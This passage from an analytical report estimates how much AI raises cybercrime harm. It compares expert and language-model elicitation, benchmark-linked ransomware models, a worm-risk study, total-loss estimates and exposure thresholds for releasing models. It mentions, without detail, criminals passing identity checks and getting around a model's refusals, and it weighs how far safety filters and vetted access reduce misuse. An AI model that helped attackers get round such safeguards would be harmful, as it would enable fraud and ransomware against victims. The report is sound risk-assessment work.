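| Spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% (60–90%) | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% | 30% |
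| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The table leaves out six steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, such as sending the stolen files out of the network.

Murray and colleagues calculate their baseline and AI-assisted figures differently, so comparing them directly can understate the effect of AI. The baseline figures are products of most likely values, while the AI-assisted ones are the peaks of simulated distributions. For skewed terms like these, the peak is usually much lower than the product. They list $103 million as the most likely yearly harm with late-2025 AI, against a baseline of $102 million, and a most likely success rate of 1.6%, against a baseline of 6.4%.

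Multiplying the most likely values in every column gives a fairer comparison. Harm then rises to about $260 million (2.5 times the baseline) with late-2025 AI and $590 million (nearly 6 times) with the stronger system. With late-2025 AI, the success rate rises by a factor of 1.7, the number of gangs by 1.2, and attempts and losses by about 1.1 each. The team's simulated 90% ranges are $9 million to $1.7 billion for late-2025 AI and $30 million to $2.9 billion for the stronger system.

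### What a solved puzzle is worth to a criminal

An estimator has to judge how much an AI system's success on a test would help a real attacker, and specialists disagree about this. Murray and colleagues encountered the problem in a pilot study in early 2025, in which they asked experts about a single step, whether a criminal group manages to create and install malware. The experts knew that the baseline probability was 25% and worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop.

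One of the five tasks the experts considered took the fastest human team 42 minutes. If an AI system could solve that task, the four experts in one group expected the criminals to succeed 35–45% of the time. The three in the other group expected 27–28%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable assistant would help them a lot. The second group thought that competition puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware involves many connected problems at once. For an AI system that could solve the hardest tasks, the combined estimates were 40–65%.

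Both groups had seen the same test result, so more results of the same kind would not have settled the argument. The team recommended experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out the real step. Such experiments are expensive, and nobody can run one with a foreign intelligence service, so the larger study still relied on benchmarks and judgement.

### Nine experts, two rounds

For the ransomware attack on smaller firms, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The study used an expert elicitation method called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by skilled forecasters, and answered again alone.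 With ten terms and five tasks for each, every expert made 50 estimates per round.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. This is partly because a success rate of 6.4% can rise by a factor of 16 at most, while the number of gangs that might exist has no such limit.

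The experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs, perhaps ones that reuse old ransomware code. Others replied that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could save a gang much of the time it spends finding flaws and writing attack code, but the gang might not want to launch many more attacks if that attracted the police. The experts were also unsure whether an AI system good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

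An expert whose estimate is far from the group average has reason to give a wide range. The team measured whether each expert did this by correlating the width of their ranges with their distance from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts stayed confident when their colleagues disagreed with them. This affects the result because the simulation weights every expert equally. One expert gave an AI-assisted value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task, which suggests that long questionnaires produce some careless answers.

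### Language models in place of experts

Repeating this for the other eight attacks would have taken too much of the experts' time, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it for estimates and ranges under each of five invented identities, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

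Human experts and a language model both estimated the ransomware attack on smaller firms, so their answers can be compared. For probabilities, the language model's answers were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if three quantities were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In the full calculation, the increase in harm based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the language model's.

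This does not prove that the language model was wrong, since nobody knows the true values. The humans' average was also higher than most of their own simulated totals because a few very large values pulled it up. But the estimates for the other eight attacks would probably have been larger, and their ranges wider, if people had made them.

The five identities also agreed with one another more than the nine humans did. Murray and colleagues mention that the identities may be too similar. Five answers from one language model share the mistakes it tends to make, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers. The answers were also sometimes inconsistent, with a lower estimate of the help from an AI system that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task.

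### What the nine models found

With late-2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine attacks, and it rose most in phishing by amateurs. The language model's explanation was that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. The results show no clear tendency for AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

No single term explained most of the increase across the attacks, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The language model's explanation was that more attacks raise the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. This result conflicts with the working-hours model of scams, in which automation could multiply an operator's contacts by 20. The difference may be real, because a ransomware gang has to work inside each network, while a scammer can send messages in bulk. It may also reflect the language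 model's low estimates of quantities.

Under the ransomware models, AI would mainly increase attacks on smaller firms. The number of gangs that target large firms barely changes, and their successful attacks increase only modestly. An assessor who watched only for attacks on famous companies could miss most of the added harm. Among electricity companies, however, the number of attackers rises faster for the large ones.

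All four terms contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty of the total. In the invented scam, the success rate accounted for only 2% of the variance because a test had measured it to within a factor of two. In this model, the success rate is a product of many guesses. For ransomware with late-2025 AI, its 90% range is 0.4–15%, with the top 34 times the bottom. The ratio of top to bottom is 16 for the number of gangs, 8 for attempts and 7 for recovery costs.

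If these terms are independent and roughly lognormal, the success rate accounts for 45% of the variance of the logarithm of harm, and the top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. That matches the team's simulation. If a test narrowed the success rate's range so that the top was 2 times the bottom instead of 34 times, the top of the range for total harm would be about 55 times the bottom. The success rate would then account for only 3% of the variance and the number of gangs for 47%. This would require test targets that resemble the firms gangs actually attack.

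In the other two attacks, espionage and ransomware against large firms, harm appeared to fall with AI because the language model gave narrow ranges and predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Small reductions compound when the terms are multiplied. If each of four terms falls by 10%, the total falls by 34%. But a skilled group that found AI unhelpful could stop using it, so any lasting fall in harm is more likely to come from better defences than from attackers' own tools. A simple correction would be to keep AI-assisted values at or above the baseline unless attackers have a reason to keep using a tool that hinders them.

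Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider them more useful for comparing options, such as which defences to improve first. Besides the doubts about the estimators, the models assume that defenders do not respond and that every attacker has full access to the AI system, with no working safeguards. If only half of the gangs used AI, an uplift of 2.5 would shrink to 1.75.

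### When attackers' AI outgrows the benchmark

When the team ran its simulations, the best score on Cybench was 55%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later AI models have solved nearly all of it. The terms linked to Cybench in the SaferAI models should therefore now take their highest values.

For the ransomware attack on smaller firms, raising only the Cybench terms from their late-2025 values to their highest ones increases the product of the most likely values by about 7%, while doing the same with only the BountyBench terms roughly doubles it. The human experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. Almost complete success on Cybench is therefore weak evidence of a large increase in harm, at least by these estimates.

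The larger problem, which solved ranges share, is that two AI models that solve every Cybench task get identical values, even if only one of them can break into a well-secured network like Zero Energy. The team's rules call for benchmarks that current systems have not yet solved, so Cybench would no longer qualify.

SaferAI said in 2026 that it was working on other inputs for the models, including cyber ranges, records of how AI systems behave and reports of real incidents. A range would be closer to a real intrusion, but AI models are solving ranges quickly too. Incident data could also test the models' predictions, which the team had not yet done at that point.

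### Would a direct question work better?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the pilot study, doubts that the method is worth the effort. He would instead show experts an AI system, tell them everything known about its abilities and ask how much damage it will do in a year. They could explain their reasoning and build their own models, but the final estimate would be their own judgment. He thinks this would be more accurate, especially when the experts know much more about a system than its scores on two benchmarks.

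He also objects that the product leaves out things that could change the answer completely. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will try it. If losses grow, companies will spend more on security, and governments may intervene. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, but publishing those flaws may help attackers if users are slow to install the patches. An expert who answers a direct question can allow for all of this, at least roughly.

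The SaferAI team replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to answer. It also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting up a question led to better estimates, but acknowledged that the findings might not apply to this kind of model. Experts asked directly for a total may also imagine different attacks, victims or levels of access to AI without saying so. And a single total does not show which step of an attack a defender should try to block.

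Roger was not persuaded by the argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they agree on every term but still disagree about the total, he argued, they must disagree about how the terms combine, and using the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. The team answered that some of the disagreement about totals comes from people picturing different scenarios, and that narrow questions can remove it. It accepted that assuming fixed defences and attacker behaviour is probably the models' greatest weakness, and was unsure whether combining the narrow answers loses more accuracy than asking narrow questions gains.

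Roger has the stronger case about the reactions that the formula leaves out. In the invented scam, doubling the success rate added between $41 million and $300 million a year in harm, depending on how attackers and defenders responded. An assessor can still use the formula by adding those reactions as separate terms. An expert's direct answer would include some guess about them, but other people could check that guess only if the expert wrote it down.

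It is still unclear which method is more accurate. To test this, researchers could randomly divide experts into two groups and ask them about a figure that will be known a year later, such as total ransom payments. One group would estimate the total directly, and the other would estimate each term. Repeating this over several years and types of attack would show which method comes closer. The SaferAI team would like to use both methods and check one against the other, but has not had the time or money.

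### Learning from new evidence

SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks. They can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but cannot use success at one step to update the probability of success at another. In a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to combine many kinds of evidence, including benchmarks and attempts by human testers to misuse a system.

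Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each step of an attack 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. Before an attack, the average chance of success at the second step is 50%. Once a gang has completed the first step, it has an 80% chance of being skilled, so its chance of success at the second step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A network that represents skill makes this update automatically, but it also needs an estimate of how many gangs are skilled, the kind of quantity SaferAI's experts found hardest to estimate.

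For phishing, Jackson and colleagues consider AI-written messages, better choice of targets, automated infrastructure and AI-based defences. They mainly aim to help companies and governments decide when an AI system has become too risky, and they argue that most companies' current limits depend too heavily on what a system can do in tests. A limit based on expected harm would need more evidence but would be closer to what people want to prevent.

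### When one attack dominates the total

A rare but enormous attack needs a different kind of estimate. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026 by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, considers worms that destroy or lock data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. Worms are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves.

The study treats developing an "elite exploit" as the main obstacle for attackers. An elite exploit is a way to break into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive remote control and requires no click or other mistake by a user. The study then considers how many groups could develop one, how many would be willing to release a worm, and how much damage would follow. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, the added damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars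 a year.

The researchers also asked a small number of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to estimate the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when respondents assumed that the AI capability was widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of expected yearly damage from worms also rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These questions are close to what Roger recommends, because respondents estimated the damage itself. The answers are very uncertain because the sample was small.

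Even so, the result matters for any estimate that adds up harm across types of attack. The baseline harm in SaferAI's model of ransomware against smaller firms is about $0.1 billion a year. If the worm estimate is even roughly right, an assessor could get every term of that model right and still miss most of the total harm by leaving out worms.

An estimate for worms is also much harder to check. If the 128 successful ransomware attacks in SaferAI's baseline became 256, good incident records would show the change within a year. If AI raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm from 5% to 15%, expected harm would rise by at least $1 billion a year, but most years would still pass without such a worm. The chance of five years without one would be 77% at the lower risk and 44% at the higher, so even five such years would barely help an assessor tell which risk was right.

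## Working down from total losses

An assessor can avoid counting scammers altogether by starting with the damage cybercrime already does and estimating how much AI increases it:

**increase in yearly harm = total yearly harm × percentage increase due to AI**

If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and AI raises that by 5%, AI adds $25 billion. This calculation doesn't require figures for operators or attempts, and it includes attacks that nobody has modelled. But the total is hard to measure, and the percentage is hard to estimate because it has to combine all of AI's effects on success rates, volume and losses, after attackers and defenders have reacted.

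### Estimates from billions to trillions

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime damage for GovAI. They took seven directly from published sources and worked out the other 20 from data such as victim surveys, official complaints, cryptocurrency payments and scammers' reported earnings. Earlier estimates of the global total ran from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars.

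Some of the highest figures come from three models that RAND, a US research organisation, published in 2018. They put the total at $0.8 trillion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what attackers could destroy or steal, but leave out the probability of an attack. The second treats a cornfield, for example, as exposed to hackers. The third takes the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applies it to whole industries, although such records mostly cover serious incidents. Its total is about 22% of world economic output. Lukosiute and colleagues regard all three as estimates of what could be lost in theory.

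They put more trust in surveys that ask a random sample of people or firms whether they have been victims, because these include victims who never complained. Their own total adds up losses to businesses, losses to individuals and spending on defence.

### How GovAI reached $500 billion

The business part starts from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the previous year, 43% had noticed a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. The worst incident cost the affected firms £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three figures gives about £570, or $726, per business in the survey. Lukosiute and colleagues then scale this up:

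| Step | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the worst incident to all incidents in a year | 3 | The team's judgement |
| From one business to all UK businesses with employees | 1.43 million | Official count |
| From businesses to the whole UK economy | 1.8 | Government's share of the economy |
| From the UK to the world | 32 | Ratio of economic output |

The result is about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

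The first multiplier is the least certain. Firms that had noticed any attacks reported around 20 a year on average. The worldwide figure would be $60 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, and $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost as much as the worst. The average cost is also uncertain. Fewer than 80 of the firms used to calculate it had 250 or more employees, so including or missing one very large employer could change it considerably.

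For individuals, the team uses a 2020 survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, which asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six types of cybercrime. Losses averaged $49 per adult, counting those who lost nothing. Bank and card fraud made up $38 of that, although only about 1.1% of the sample, or roughly 110 people, had lost money to it. Because losses are heavy-tailed, a few of these victims' answers may have a large effect on the worldwide figure.

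Lukosiute and colleagues raise the $49 by a quarter for inflation, divide it by the share of cybercrime that the six types cover, and multiply by 267 million US adults. They then multiply by 3.8, the ratio of world to US output. Their table lists the share covered as 14%, but the formula uses 30%, and the printed result of $240 billion matches neither. A share of 30% gives about $207 billion, close to the $200 billion they use in their total. A share of 14% would give $444 billion and raise the overall total to about $740 billion. The share matters because the six types leave out investment scams, the FBI's costliest category.

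Three market research firms put worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. The team takes $200 billion as a midpoint and assumes that half pays for prevention and half for responding to attacks, a cost that the business figure already includes.

The three parts add up to $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimates for businesses and individuals assume that losses rise in proportion to a country's economic output. This assumption may be wrong for countries with few online payments, weak defences or hostile neighbours.

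The earnings of scam centres provide a partial check on the figure for individuals. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply 370,000 to 500,000 workers by reported monthly quotas of $25,000 to $50,000, which gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year. But many workers probably miss their quotas, and the sums that bosses demand to release or sell a worker suggest earnings of at most $35 billion. They guess that the true figure lies between $35 billion and $111 billion. This is consistent with $200 billion in losses to all cybercriminals but does not confirm it.

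### Correcting for unreported crime

Official complaints offer another way to estimate the total:

**worldwide losses = US reported losses × (world output ÷ US output) ÷ reporting rate**

Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024. Multiplying by 3.8 gives about $63 billion worldwide if everyone reports. The total is about $630 billion at a reporting rate of 10% and $70 billion at 90%. Lukosiute and colleagues consider 90% extreme and include it to show how much the total depends on the reporting rate.

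Measured reporting rates are mostly near the low end. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre said that it heard from 10–12% of US cybercrime victims in 2016. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, finds that 13% of scam victims reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes another survey in which 15% of scam victims told federal law enforcement, 28% told state or local police, and 58% told their bank or card company. The rate has to match the agency, because dividing the FBI's figure by the 58% who told a bank would give a total that is far too low.

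These rates are also shares of victims, while the formula needs the share of losses that is reported. The two differ if people who lose more are more likely to report. Gallup estimates that scams cost US adults $68 billion in 2025, and people reported about $16 billion in losses to the FTC, which is 24% of Gallup's estimate. If 13% of victims account for 24% of the losses, those who report lose about twice as much as those who don't. This comparison is rough because the two sources define scams differently and some of the 13% reported to other agencies. Still, using 24% instead of 10% would cut the worldwide estimate from $630 billion to about $260 billion.

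Gallup's $68 billion estimate is uncertain. Gallup asked only about each household's costliest scam of the year, which makes the total too low, but it also counted money that victims later got back, which makes the total too high as a measure of final losses. The estimate represents 15.1 million victims who lost about $4,500 each. The survey's average loss per scam is higher, at $5,578, because it also covers scams against other household members. Half of the scams cost $500 or less.

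### Where the $150 billion came from

In July 2026, TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) reported a much larger figure for US losses. It rounds up an estimate of $148.2 billion from *The Scam Economy* (2026) by the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer advocacy group. The group multiplied the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025 by 7.1, because only about 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 government survey had told law enforcement. The first edition, published in March, used the $16.6 billion reported for 2024, which the same multiplier turns into about $118 billion.

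TechSpot describes the 14% as victims who contacted federal authorities, but the Consumer Federation of America refers to law enforcement in general, which includes local police. If fewer than 14% went to the FBI, the multiplier should be higher. The group mentions studies with reporting rates of 4–5%, which would put losses at roughly $420 billion to $520 billion. But if victims report 24% of losses by value to the FBI, as the Gallup comparison suggests they do to the FTC, the total would be only $87 billion.

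The multiplier is even less certain for companies, because the 14% comes from a survey of individual fraud victims. The group uses it to scale $3 billion in reported losses from business email compromise up to $21.6 billion.

The group estimates that losses rose by about 26% between 2024 and 2025. Because it uses a fixed multiplier, this is the same percentage rise as in losses reported to the FBI. The estimate would have risen by just as much if actual losses had stayed the same and victims had become more willing to report them.

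### Why AI's effect doesn't show up in the totals

If cybercrime losses total $500 billion a year, a 20% increase adds $100 billion, a 2% increase adds $10 billion and a 0.2% increase adds $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues based these amounts on existing danger thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework refers to harm of hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI and a California law, SB 53, use $1 billion. Adding $100 billion would require losses to double if the true total were $100 billion, but to rise by only 10% if it were $1 trillion.

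Repeated surveys could still detect a change despite the wide interval if their errors stayed the same. A yearly survey that always missed half of all losses would still show a 20% rise as 20%. But the errors also change. If the share of losses that victims report rose from 10% to 12%, reported losses would grow by 20% with no additional crime. The mix of crimes changes too. The six types in the 2020 survey fell from 30% of cybercrime to 14% in five years, by Lukosiute and colleagues' count, so a survey that kept asking about those six would miss much of the growth in other types.

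Sampling error adds more uncertainty. Gallup's survey found about 310 people who had been scammed in 2025. If Gallup repeated it at the same size, the margin of error on the change in the number of victims would be about ±15%, so a 20% rise would be barely detectable. Reducing the margin to ±2% would take around 300,000 respondents in each survey, and ±0.2% would take 30 million. Measuring the change in total losses would take even larger samples, because the average loss depends heavily on a few victims.

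Even a clear rise in losses would not show what caused it. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 26% in 2025, more than the 20% rise that would equal $100 billion worldwide, but nobody knows how much reported losses would have grown without AI. New scam compounds or publicity for the FBI's complaint site could also have raised the figure, and better bank checks could have hidden part of AI's effect.

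Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest looking beyond total losses. Researchers would choose a representative set of attacks and watch for signs of AI use, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in the number of workers that scam operations need. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether AI had raised damage by a set amount, such as 20%. This would use more evidence than a single total, but the panel would still have to turn signs of AI use into a percentage increase in damage. SaferAI's experts struggled with the same step when they tried to turn test scores into success rates.

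### Crimes that mention AI

Another way to find the percentage is to count the crimes that involve AI. For 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, or 2.2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of reported losses. According to PPC Land, the FBI applied the AI label only when the person complaining referred to AI directly. The table compares these losses with the totals for four types of crime.

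| Type of crime, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |

The differences may reflect what victims notice more than what criminals use. A victim may later realise that a video of a celebrity promoting an investment was fake, but a well-written email asking for a payment gives little sign of whether AI wrote it. All 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used AI, yet only 2% of reported romance losses are labelled as involving AI. The FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

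The Consumer Federation of America multiplies the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion. This corrects for victims who did not complain, but not for those who complained without realising that the criminal had used AI. In a press release, the Federation (2026) says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but that money is already part of the $148.2 billion, because the FBI's AI label overlaps with its other categories.

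Even a perfect count of AI-assisted crimes would not measure the harm AI causes, since some of the scams would have worked anyway. If criminals using AI take 25% more than they would have taken without it, AI causes only a fifth of their takings. In general,

**harm caused by AI = losses from AI-assisted crimes × (1 − 1 ÷ uplift)**

With an uplift of 1.25, AI would have caused $179 million of the FBI's $893 million. If the true losses from AI-assisted crimes were ten times the FBI's figure, AI would have caused about $1.8 billion. The FBI's figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the harm AI causes. Any count of AI-assisted crimes may also leave out some of that harm. For example, a scammer who saves time by using AI on one scam could use that time to run another without AI.

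Today's total already includes some of AI's effect, so it is not a true baseline. If criminals use AI in half of cybercrime by value, and AI multiplies the losses from those crimes by 1.5, then AI causes about $83 billion of a $500 billion total. That is a 20% increase over the $417 billion that would have been lost without AI. Applying the 20% to the $500 billion total would overstate AI's contribution as $100 billion.

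### Dividing $500 billion among ten attacks

Anterola and colleagues combine the two approaches in their proposal for common danger thresholds. They start from the $500 billion total, divide it among ten types of attack, and estimate how much AI adds to each. The table gives their values for an AI model that anyone can use over the internet and that is as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

| Type of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Success rate | Loss per success | Harm without AI | Extra attempts due to AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm added by AI |
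|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email compromise and similar deception | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
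| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
| Unknown flaws in well-defended targets | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | $25 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.18 billion |
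| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12 billion | 2% | 0.1% | Under $0.01 billion |
| Total | | | | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The added $67.9 billion is an increase of about 14%. Anterola and colleagues say that the values are their own assumptions and that they chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion. The rows are therefore not evidence for the total, and if one is too high, others must be too low.

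The ransomware rows total $155 billion a year, which looks too high. As a check, SaferAI used a published estimate of $813 million for all ransom payments in 2024. Ransoms make up about a fifth of the harm in SaferAI's model, so that estimate would imply roughly $4 billion in total. Hidden payments and higher recovery costs at large firms could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of nearly 40. The table also has no separate line for investment or romance scams, and it spreads GovAI's $100 billion of defence spending across the attacks as if it were part of the loss from each success.

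In the AI columns, Anterola and colleagues count only the extra attempts, so they leave out any gain to attackers who were already active. They assume that AI-assisted attempts against smaller firms succeed 30% of the time, but they keep the success rate of the original 500,000 attempts at 20%. If every attempt in the first six rows reached the higher rate, AI would add about $164 billion, more than twice their estimate.

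Most of the added harm also doesn't depend on the cyber-range test that is supposed to measure the danger. The 60% success rate in the two rows for large firms comes from Mythos Preview completing the range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 runs. A model that never completed it would add nothing in those two rows, but the total would still be $49.9 billion, compared with $79.9 billion for a model that succeeded every time. The 60% is itself doubtful, because the success rates that Anterola and colleagues list for each step of such an attack, taken from SaferAI's ransomware model, multiply to only 8.4%.

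If defenders' use of AI cancelled half of the added harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of that harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

### What the release of a model changes

Anterola and colleagues next multiply the added harm by a figure for how exposed the model is to criminals, which is 1 for open public access. The figure depends on who can get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work, how often they escape detection and how much leaks out by other routes.

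| Who can use the model | Exposure | Added harm if the total is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, online | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online, with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
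| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

For vetted customers, the exposure is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for state-backed groups, which can pose as legitimate companies. These figures are also assumed rather than measured.

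To find how much exposure a limit would allow, Anterola and colleagues divide the limit by the harm added under public access:

**maximum exposure = $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%**

For a limit of $1 billion, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access, leaving at most about 1.5%. For a limit of $500 million, at most about 0.74% could remain. These maximums depend on the assumed total cost of cybercrime. With the $1 billion limit, the maximum is 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.74% if it costs $1 trillion. If existing attackers also benefit from AI, so that the added harm is $164 billion, the maximum for the $1 billion limit falls from about 1.5% to about 0.6%.

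The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a year's total harm from millions of mostly small attacks, and acknowledge that a total above $1 billion would not mean that a model had crossed the legal threshold.

Anterola and colleagues are most confident that the yearly harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview would exceed their $1 billion limit, because it would do so even if total cybercrime is only $100 billion. But this result follows almost entirely from the size of the total. If the total is $500 billion, any tool that raises cybercrime by more than 0.2% exceeds the limit, and by their own calculation, a model that cannot complete the cyber range would cause nearly 50 times that much harm. The limit would therefore do little to separate unusually dangerous models from ordinary ones. They instead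 propose extra safeguards once a model's success rate on the range is clearly above zero, and they say this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

The result for vetted customers is more useful to a company deciding how to release a model, but it is also more easily overturned. The estimate of $0.32 billion is below the $1 billion limit, but would exceed it if the exposure figures were a little over three times as high. To replace those figures with evidence, auditors would need to know how often criminals pass the identity checks, take over approved accounts or get around the model's refusals. Anterola and colleagues say some of this data may not be publicly available.
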